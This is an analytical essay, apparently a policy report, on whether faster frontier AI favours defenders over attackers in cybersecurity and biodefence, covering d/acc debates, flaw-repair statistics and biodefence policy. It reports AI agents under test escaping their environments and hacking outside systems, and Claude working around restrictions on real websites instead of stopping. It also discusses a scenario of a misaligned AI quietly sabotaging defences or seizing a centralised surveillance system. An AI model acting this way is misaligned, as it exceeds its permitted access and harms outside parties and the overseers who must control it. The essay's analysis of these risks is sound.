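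Tom Davidson, another participant, thought staff could catch the sabotage. They could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology, ask human experts for theirs, and treat a good idea that the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo compared this with asking outside experts for their ten best suggestions on how OpenAI should prevent a concentration of power. Even if the company were following none of them, most people would not conclude that it was malicious. He conceded that the check might work if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he expected the managers to trust it.

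Kokotajlo concludes that the most powerful AI at any given time has to be aligned, and that weaker systems matter less. A careful developer could easily read this as a reason to hurry, so that trustworthy people build the strongest AI first. That would bring back the leader Buterin wanted to do without. But Kokotajlo doesn't draw this conclusion. He agrees with Buterin that a single dominant AI project should not be treated as the only way forward, and he wants an international body to govern AGI development.

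Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar position from the opposite starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and they doubt that defensive acceleration can work, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. They discuss it as a remedy for a world with little regulation, and compare that world with three others using ratings based on their own judgement.

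| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threats of sabotage keep AI slow | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, a country that gave up on d/acc and built a national project would reduce the danger from terrorists but increase the dangers of war and tyranny. The risk of losing control of the AI would not fall.

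Buterin argues that relying on a trusted leader fails in exactly the case the critics describe. He wants defence to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, because if a dominant power watches everyone in order to stop attackers, a powerful AI could take over that system and use it to attack. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's managers wrongly think their AI is aligned, so a single trusted leader would hand the whole system to a misaligned AI. If hospitals and laboratories were secured separately, the AI would at least have to overcome thousands of them one by one.

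Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but he doesn't think it always is. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone bulletproof. Armour might be useless against an unaligned superintelligence, and Buterin's reply doesn't remove that danger. Buterin admits that his arguments are stronger if superintelligence takes longer than the story assumes, and Kokotajlo agrees that more time would leave more room to build and install defences. A developer who cites d/acc as a reason to reach superintelligence sooner would therefore leave less time to build the defences that d/acc relies on.

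## Whether stronger models help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity

The best theoretical reason to expect stronger AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019). In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, they concluded that in some conflicts, including the hunt for software flaws, extra effort by both sides helps attackers when both are doing little and helps defenders once both are doing a lot.

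For example, an attacker can go round half a border wall, so a defender who pays for the other half gets much more than twice the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

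### A program with ten flaws

In software, the gaps in the wall are flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe look at *zero-days*, which an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the program do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defenders find *D*. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days. This is the number of flaws the attacker has found, multiplied by the share that the defenders have missed.

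If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, so the extra searching has made the program less safe. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides helps the defenders, and the attacker's expected number falls to 1.6 when each side finds eight flaws and to zero when each finds all ten.

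Garfinkel and Dafoe made simplifying assumptions, some of which matter a good deal for AI. They treated attackers' and defenders' discoveries as unrelated, but if both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do this all the time. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, and expected it to favour defenders decisively only if the tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

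Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more hopeful. He has called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This only helps defenders who look for the defects. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that any effort by an attacker gets results if the defender makes none.

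The calculation also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as defenders know about it, but somebody has to write a repair and users have to install it. Let *f* be the share of the flaws defenders find that are repaired in time. The attacker then has *A* × (*N* − *fD*) / *N* usable flaws. The table gives rounded results for the program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair an eighth |
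|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, the attacker's total never falls, however hard both sides search. Better flaw-finding then helps the attacker at every level of effort. So the effect of a stronger model depends heavily on how quickly defenders fix what they find.

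Whether stronger models help defenders more than attackers is more useful to know than which side is ahead now. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use "balance" to mean several things, including how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does and how difficult it is. Whichever they mean, the goal is to shift the balance towards defence.

### From findings to repairs

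By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview. Most partners had found hundreds in their own software, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

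Anthropic did not publish how many of these flaws the partners had repaired. It was withholding most details until users had installed the fixes, because attackers can use published flaws.

Its record for open-source software is easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) has scanned open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It pays six security firms to check some of the results and publishes the totals on a dashboard. These were the totals for flaws of every severity on 2 November 2026.

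| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the problems Anthropic reported to them, about an eighth, but many users may not have installed the new versions.

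The models are good at finding real bugs. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, although this share includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The models are worse at judging how dangerous a bug is. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 62 per cent. If the partners' 10,000 flaws had not been checked in a similar way and the same share held up, about 6,200 would remain, which is still a large number.

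Maintainers were stricter than the reviewers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws when its detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he accepts that AI is very useful for finding them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

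Even if Anthropic's totals are right, repairs are falling behind. Between late August and early November, the models found about 11,800 more possible flaws and maintainers fixed 208, or about one repair for every 57 possible flaws found. At roughly 20 repairs a week, maintainers would need about four years to work through the flaws Anthropic has already reported. This estimate is rough because some reports need no repair and Anthropic probably misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce.

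In May, Anthropic expected many more repairs to arrive as the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws privately ran out, but it also described a shortage of people to make them. A serious bug takes two weeks to repair on average, and most open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. This shortage led Anthropic to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

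The reports are private, so the backlog becomes dangerous when attackers have models that can find the same flaws. By then, Anthropic's search had found many of the same flaws more than once, which suggests that similar models will often find the same ones. That overlap helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, where knowing about a flaw is enough to protect against it, but it helps much less if seven out of eight reported flaws are still unpatched.

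### What the Firefox numbers measure

Firefox is the best public example of developers fixing security bugs as fast as they are found. In 2025 its maker, Mozilla, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, according to the chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes. Mozilla fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

The most famous of these numbers is 271, the number of bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the sources of the other 152 fixes in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs.

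Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives a high rating to bugs that cause certain kinds of memory error during ordinary browsing. It assumes that an attacker could exploit these bugs with enough effort, but usually does not test this. An attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a confined process with few powers. The figures therefore measure how much hardening Mozilla did, but they cannot be converted into a number of prevented attacks.

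The 271 bugs are also weaker evidence about the new model than they look. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes how Anthropic's researchers searched the browser with an older Claude model earlier in the year and found 14 high-severity bugs. Between the two searches, Mozilla built a system that lets a model run tests, throws out reports it cannot reproduce, removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers. Mozilla credits both the better models and this system for the increase. Without a run of the older model on the finished system at the same scale, nobody can say how much each contributed.

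More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla owns its code and employs engineers who know it, so it could fix what was found faster than a volunteer with a day job could. Older work also helped. The logs record many attempts by the model to escape the sandbox through routes that Mozilla had already closed by redesigning part of the browser, without any help from AI.

If Holley is right that Mozilla's bugs are finite, each new search should eventually find fewer than the last, but in the spring the number found was still rising steeply. Mozilla plans to have models check each code change as engineers make it, which would help meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them.

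### What attackers have done

Attackers have also been using AI more. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database compiled from published reports, lists 5 attacks involving AI in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In 2024 AI only assisted human attackers, but it carried out part or all of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

About half of the 289 cases are confirmed, meaning the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated with evidence that the attackers used AI. In most of the others, investigators inferred the use of AI from code the attackers left behind. The database can only include attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, and part of the increase may reflect growing interest in the subject.

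In May 2026 Google announced that criminals had used AI to write an exploit for a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computers, the first confirmed case of its kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably got in the way. The tool's maker has since repaired the flaw. Google writes in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

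By November, Google had reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated cyberattack. Their system was fast but left plenty of traces for investigators, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). It targeted flaws that already had patches, as Markovic reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The attackers therefore needed only to find organisations that had not yet installed the patches, which is easy to do.

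Google also found that state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use systems of several cooperating AI agents, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider, investigated by Microsoft, in which the attackers reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. A defence that relies on a person reading an alert the next morning would be too slow to stop such an attack.

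Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). India's national cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Better code would do little against that kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse attacks that deceive people, and it is hard to see how defenders could find and fix every way of fooling an employee.

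These reports don't show that attackers are winning, however, because break-ins usually make the news only when they succeed, and no database counts the ones that were prevented. In one of the few reported exceptions, Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

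### Tests of attacking skill

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on two cyber ranges, which simulate attacks with many steps. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, its Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both end to end. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs similarly on its cyber evaluations, so Anthropic's lead was short. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws.

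The security company XBOW tested how well Mythos Preview attacks websites and called it a significant improvement on every existing model at this. The model also did best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of how well models turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic supported the development of both tests.

All of these tests measure attacking skill. They are good evidence that general progress in AI makes models better attackers, and since defenders can use the same skill to find weak points, they also suggest that models get better at finding flaws for defenders. But they don't measure how quickly an organisation can repair what a model finds. A government institute that wanted to know which side gains would have to test both attack and defence, ideally by having one model attack a network while another defends it.

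### Break-ins by models under test

In 2026, some of the harm came from the developers' own tests, including the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

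On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These incidents are few, and neither company has reported damage on the scale of a major criminal attack. But they should count in judging whether stronger models help defenders more than attackers, because staged access does nothing to prevent them. Building and testing a more capable model can harm outsiders before defenders have received it. Developers could reduce this harm by isolating their tests better, but skipping the tests is not a solution, because they would then release models without knowing how dangerous they were.

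### Proofs and codebreaking

Some uses of AI favour whoever owns the code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which other developers build into their programs. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert work, including 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

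A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in a program without anyone finding each one. An attacker who reads a proof that a program has no memory errors learns only that looking for one would be pointless.

The guarantees are narrow, though. For a library for one type of chip, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, other kinds of program or other kinds of flaw. Similar work could also help attackers. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs before it could complete a proof, and an attacker could use a similar model to find such bugs in a library that its maintainers had not yet verified. But once a maintainer has a proof and users have installed the proven version, defenders keep the advantage as long as the proof matches the code.

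Anthropic's results on cryptography, published on 30 November, help both defenders and attackers. An unreleased Claude model had been studying lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three of the four papers support the security of some of these methods. The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than exponential time.

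A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new encryption. The American standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

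The discovery warns defenders of a possible weakness before anyone has a quantum computer large enough to exploit it. But attackers also learn where to look for a better attack, and they can store encrypted messages now to decrypt later. This is probably the best example in favour of a careful developer making such discoveries first, because a hostile intelligence service would have kept this one secret. Even with early warning, organisations need years to replace their encryption, and a faster model would not do that for them.

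### Today's models and the next one

The evidence for giving defenders better access to existing models is strong. Claude Security is a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers.

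Mozilla similarly used Claude Opus 4.6, also on general sale, to find what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws in the most complicated parts of Firefox. It advises other developers to start now with any modern model, because building the system around the model is hard and swapping in a better one later is easy. It also reports that each model upgrade improved the whole system.

That last observation is the main evidence for the next model, but there is some more. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new code before release, so a stronger model might shorten the queue as well as lengthen it. It might also prove more properties of more programs and find flaws that today's models cannot. According to Mozilla, though, a top human researcher could have found the bugs in Firefox. The benefit came from finding so many of them so fast.

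But none of this evidence compares building a model sooner with building it later. If a developer builds its next model a year sooner, attackers also get a similar model sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, treats the net effect of such dual-use tools as an open question that policymakers and investors have to weigh case by case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster AI research may not speed up the human and institutional responses to it. For tools that find flaws, they consider it crucial whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread.

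Suppose that, in the program with ten flaws, each side finds five using today's models and defenders repair an eighth of theirs. The attacker then has 4.7 usable flaws. If the next model lets each side find eight and defenders still repair only an eighth, the attacker has 7.2. If defenders instead keep today's models and learn to repair everything they find, the attacker has 2.5. The next model would leave the attacker with fewer than that only if defenders repaired at least seven of the eight flaws they found with it, which would bring the attacker's total to 2.4 or lower.

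These numbers are invented apart from the eighth, and they assume that both sides get the new model at about the same time. A head start for defenders would improve the numbers if it was long enough for repairs. Advocates of building the next model sooner therefore need evidence that it would speed up repairs, but most published figures are about finding flaws.

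## Whether the defensive argument holds for biology

A company can often repair a flaw in its software with a few lines of code, but protecting people from a new virus takes laboratories, factories, clinics and a good deal of public cooperation. The AI companies nevertheless make much the same defensive argument for cyberdefence and biodefence.

### One set of skills for medicines and weapons

According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model that can reason about biological data and guide experiments helps scientists find medicines, but might also help an amateur recreate a dangerous pathogen. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the right materials, which OpenAI calls a real barrier but not an absolute one. OpenAI expected its next models to reach its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training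 make a biological or chemical weapon.

That July, OpenAI treated a product as High for the first time, ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for doing so before it had definitive evidence of danger. Anthropic had already added precautions to Claude 4 in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). An OpenAI executive told Axios that the safeguards needed "near perfection", a much higher standard than people expect of spam filters or bank fraud checks.

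General progress in AI has kept improving the biological skills that worry the companies. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with the filters on dangerous questions switched off. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than any earlier model on three of four tests of biological knowledge. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, but the model also did well at practical computer tasks such as designing proteins.

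OpenAI wants to give the same skills to defenders first. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, and in May it began sponsoring access for vetted groups working on outbreak detection, screening and protection without drugs. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists partners including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international coalition that wants to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

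OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration", so at least one frontier developer uses d/acc's name. It defines the term as giving an advantage to the people who build society's defences, whereas Buterin's test is about the technology itself. GPT-Rosalind would fail that test, and OpenAI implicitly agrees, since it restricts the model to approved institutions.

OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) is the fullest statement of the argument. OpenAI wants trusted partners to build strong defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm", and promises access, evaluations and help with early warning, diagnostics and treatments. It doesn't ask for larger general models, and it concedes that "biology is physical". Anthropic has said less about biodefence. Amodei suggests that quicker approval of medicines may help, but otherwise writes mostly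 about preventing misuse.

### Red Queen Bio and co-scaling

The strongest link between biodefence and the pace of AI comes from a start-up, Red Queen Bio. Seetharaman (2025) reported in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that in November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in the company, which grew out of the mRNA medicine developer Helix Nano. According to TechInformed, Red Queen Bio plans to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to work out which biological threats AI makes possible and prepare countermeasures in advance.

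Its co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi calls the idea "defensive co-scaling". He believes the biological danger grows exponentially with AI capability, so defences have to grow at the same rate. The company's methods should improve whenever the models do. He expects governments' biodefence budgets to stay nearly flat, so he wants market incentives, perhaps modelled on catastrophe insurance, to bring in some of the money flowing into AI.

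Rajaniemi admires Buterin but doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first. He thinks such capabilities have to "piggyback on general capabilities". If he is right, a developer of general models can claim that biodefence depends on its ordinary work, which is close to an argument for racing. But co-scaling would at most let defence keep up. If defenders need new models and each new model also raises the danger, faster progress improves their tools but makes their task harder. Factories and hospitals also don't grow with computing power, so the parts of defence that depend on them would fall behind as models improved.

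OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the defensive argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Seetharaman that one of the best ways to reduce risk is "more technology", which OpenAI sells. Sam Altman and a board member, Nicole Seligman, had invested in Helix Nano and were to receive shares in Red Queen Bio. OpenAI said that neither took part in approving the deal, and that its compliance officer and board members without a conflict had reviewed it.

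### Why attackers have the advantage

Amodei, whose company sells models to biologists, gives a reason to doubt the hopeful version of the argument. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, he writes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have "a strong advantage" and a catastrophe could be much worse. He gives this as a reason governments may one day need stricter rules than the tests he proposes now.

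He had explained the asymmetry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. If infections double every four days, a response that starts eight days late faces four times as many cases. Software has no close equivalent, because a company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, even if many owners are slow to install it.

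However, the attacker has an advantage only once he has a working pathogen, and getting one is difficult. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin made nobody seriously ill. A good AI tutor is dangerous mainly because it could remove these obstacles, so the most useful defences may be those that keep them in place.

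### What a better model shortens

A medical defence has to pass through several stages, and models help with some much more than with others.

| Stage | What takes the time | What a better model could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Collecting and sequencing samples, persuading officials to act | Sorting the data and noticing an unusual sequence |
| Design | Finding a molecule that works | Most of it |
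| Trials | Waiting to see whether people are protected and unharmed | Planning and analysis, perhaps some animal tests |
| Manufacture | Equipping plants and producing doses | Production methods and yields |
| Distribution | Shipping, staff, public trust | Planning, but little else |

The best recent evidence concerns protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes a test of whether a general model could design small proteins that bind to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. The protein company Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets.

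The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported 19 per cent, according to a Chinese news site's article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The gap is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different experiments. On a computer benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 43.7 per cent and RFdiffusion 27.8, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. In a second laboratory experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound.

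These results are impressive for a model that was not built for biology, but they are early. Binding is a single step, and later tests must check whether a protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe (oaoage, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026). The five targets were human proteins of interest for diseases such as cancer and inflammation, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about defending against a virus.

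General models may matter more for operating specialised tools than for replacing them. Designing a binding protein usually takes an expert who knows the target, several programs and days of routine work. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, wrote the knowledge this requires into a single protocol and had Claude do the design work. This approach could give a small vaccine laboratory skills it cannot afford to hire, though it would help a small malicious group in the same way.

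Laboratory work is also getting more efficient. An autonomous laboratory that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). In another experiment, OpenAI reported, scientists who followed GPT-5's changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA recovered 79 times as many correct copies from the same material. These gains let researchers test more ideas, but they don't shorten the time a patient's immune system takes to respond.

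Designing a vaccine can take very little time. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. A model that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Moderna could work so quickly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. For a virus from a family nobody had studied, design might take years, and a better model could help much more.

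Trials are the main delay for most medicines. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval, which the trial's lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well. A better model for finding drugs will not shorten that wait, because this drug has already been found.

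Pandemic trials can be quicker, because many people catch the disease in a short time and governments will pay for manufacturing before the results arrive. Moderna's Phase 3 trial began in late July 2020 and had a clear result by November. But this speed depends on an outbreak. That is a problem for Red Queen Bio's plan to prepare countermeasures in advance, because nobody can run an ordinary Phase 3 trial for a disease that no one has. American regulators can accept animal studies instead, but these are weaker evidence that the medicine will work in people.

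Amodei thinks AI could shorten parts of drug testing. He expects simulations to replace some animal toxicity tests, narrow the range of doses that trials have to try, and stand in for some patients in placebo groups. Regulators typically take seven to eight years to put a candidate through the whole process, and he wants them to set standards for the new methods now. He warns that without reform, AI will produce more candidates than the system can handle. Open-source maintainers already have this problem with reports of software flaws. Reform would speed up biodefence with existing models, probably by more than a better model would without reform.

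AI has the least to offer at the distribution stage. A year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Defences that need no new model

Several useful defences work without a frontier model, and some of them work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is.

The company that makes DNA to order could be the first obstacle an attacker meets. *Synthesis screening* means comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with scientists and gene-synthesis executives, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, observes that the AI CEOs were asking for protection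 against a threat their own technology had helped to create.

California acted before Congress when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Anyone who makes or sells the covered DNA and RNA in the state, or the desktop machines that produce them, must follow the federal screening framework of September 2024 and declare publicly that they do. The law makes the framework's recommendations mandatory. It also specifies that version of the framework, so a weaker federal one could not change the Californian rule (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

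The law has limits. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Its later requirements don't take effect until October 2027, and a customer outside California can still order from a company outside California. Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. Screening companies then installed an update that caught most of the rewritten versions. Better tools do help defenders here, but the AI tools were specialised, and the fix was an update to ordinary software.

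*Wastewater monitoring* looks for genetic material from viruses in sewage. It found poliovirus in London in 2022 before any doctor there had reported a case. Newer systems sequence everything in a sample, which might reveal a virus nobody was looking for. AI can help sort the data, but collecting it first requires pumps, samples and laboratories.

Filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps remove viruses from indoor air, and good masks protect people who have to go out. All of them work against an airborne pathogen from the first day of an outbreak, because nobody has to design and test a new drug first. They would do much less against a disease that spread through water or by touch. The obstacles to fitting out enough buildings are money and installation, so a smarter model would make little difference.

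Developers have done more to advocate these measures than to pay for them. OpenAI also endorsed AB 1864, which Lehane called an important physical safeguard on 9 September, after the bill had passed. The cost of complying falls on the synthesis companies, not on OpenAI. OpenAI says in its action plan that AI may speed up work on cleaner air and better respirators, and it sponsors model access for groups doing this work. Neither the plan nor the Rosalind programme includes money to buy filters, masks or sewage tests. In the plan, OpenAI asks governments to pay for testing facilities and to strengthen manufacturing.

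OpenAI led a $15 million investment round, a much smaller sum than the billion dollars of credits it committed to cyberdefence. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field has focused too much on whether AI helps novices and invested too little in defensive technology. A company that believed its own warnings could change this fairly easily by buying air filters for schools or paying for a city's sewage monitoring.

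### The gain-of-function precedent

Biologists have already had this argument about *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to prepare for it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They argued that health agencies could then watch for the same mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines sooner.

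In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing it to pause. It later exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause. From then on, a panel at the health department had to review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, though critics complained that very few proposals reached it. A broader policy was to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy, and required them to revise the DNA screening framework.

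Scientists still disagree about what the research yielded. Its defenders point out that the ferret experiments proved that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted, and gave agencies a list of mutations to look for. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch reply that surveillance covers too few animals for such a list to give much warning, that a mutation can behave differently in another strain, and that safer experiments could have taught many of the same lessons. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier thought the risk was many orders of magnitude smaller.

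This dispute has lasted because nobody can observe what would have happened without the experiments. The claim that risky work improves preparedness is hard to refute when no disaster follows, and if one does, people may still disagree about its cause. The AI companies' claim is hard to test for the same reason. They could make it easier to test by saying beforehand which vaccine, warning system or treatment a new model should make possible, and by when.

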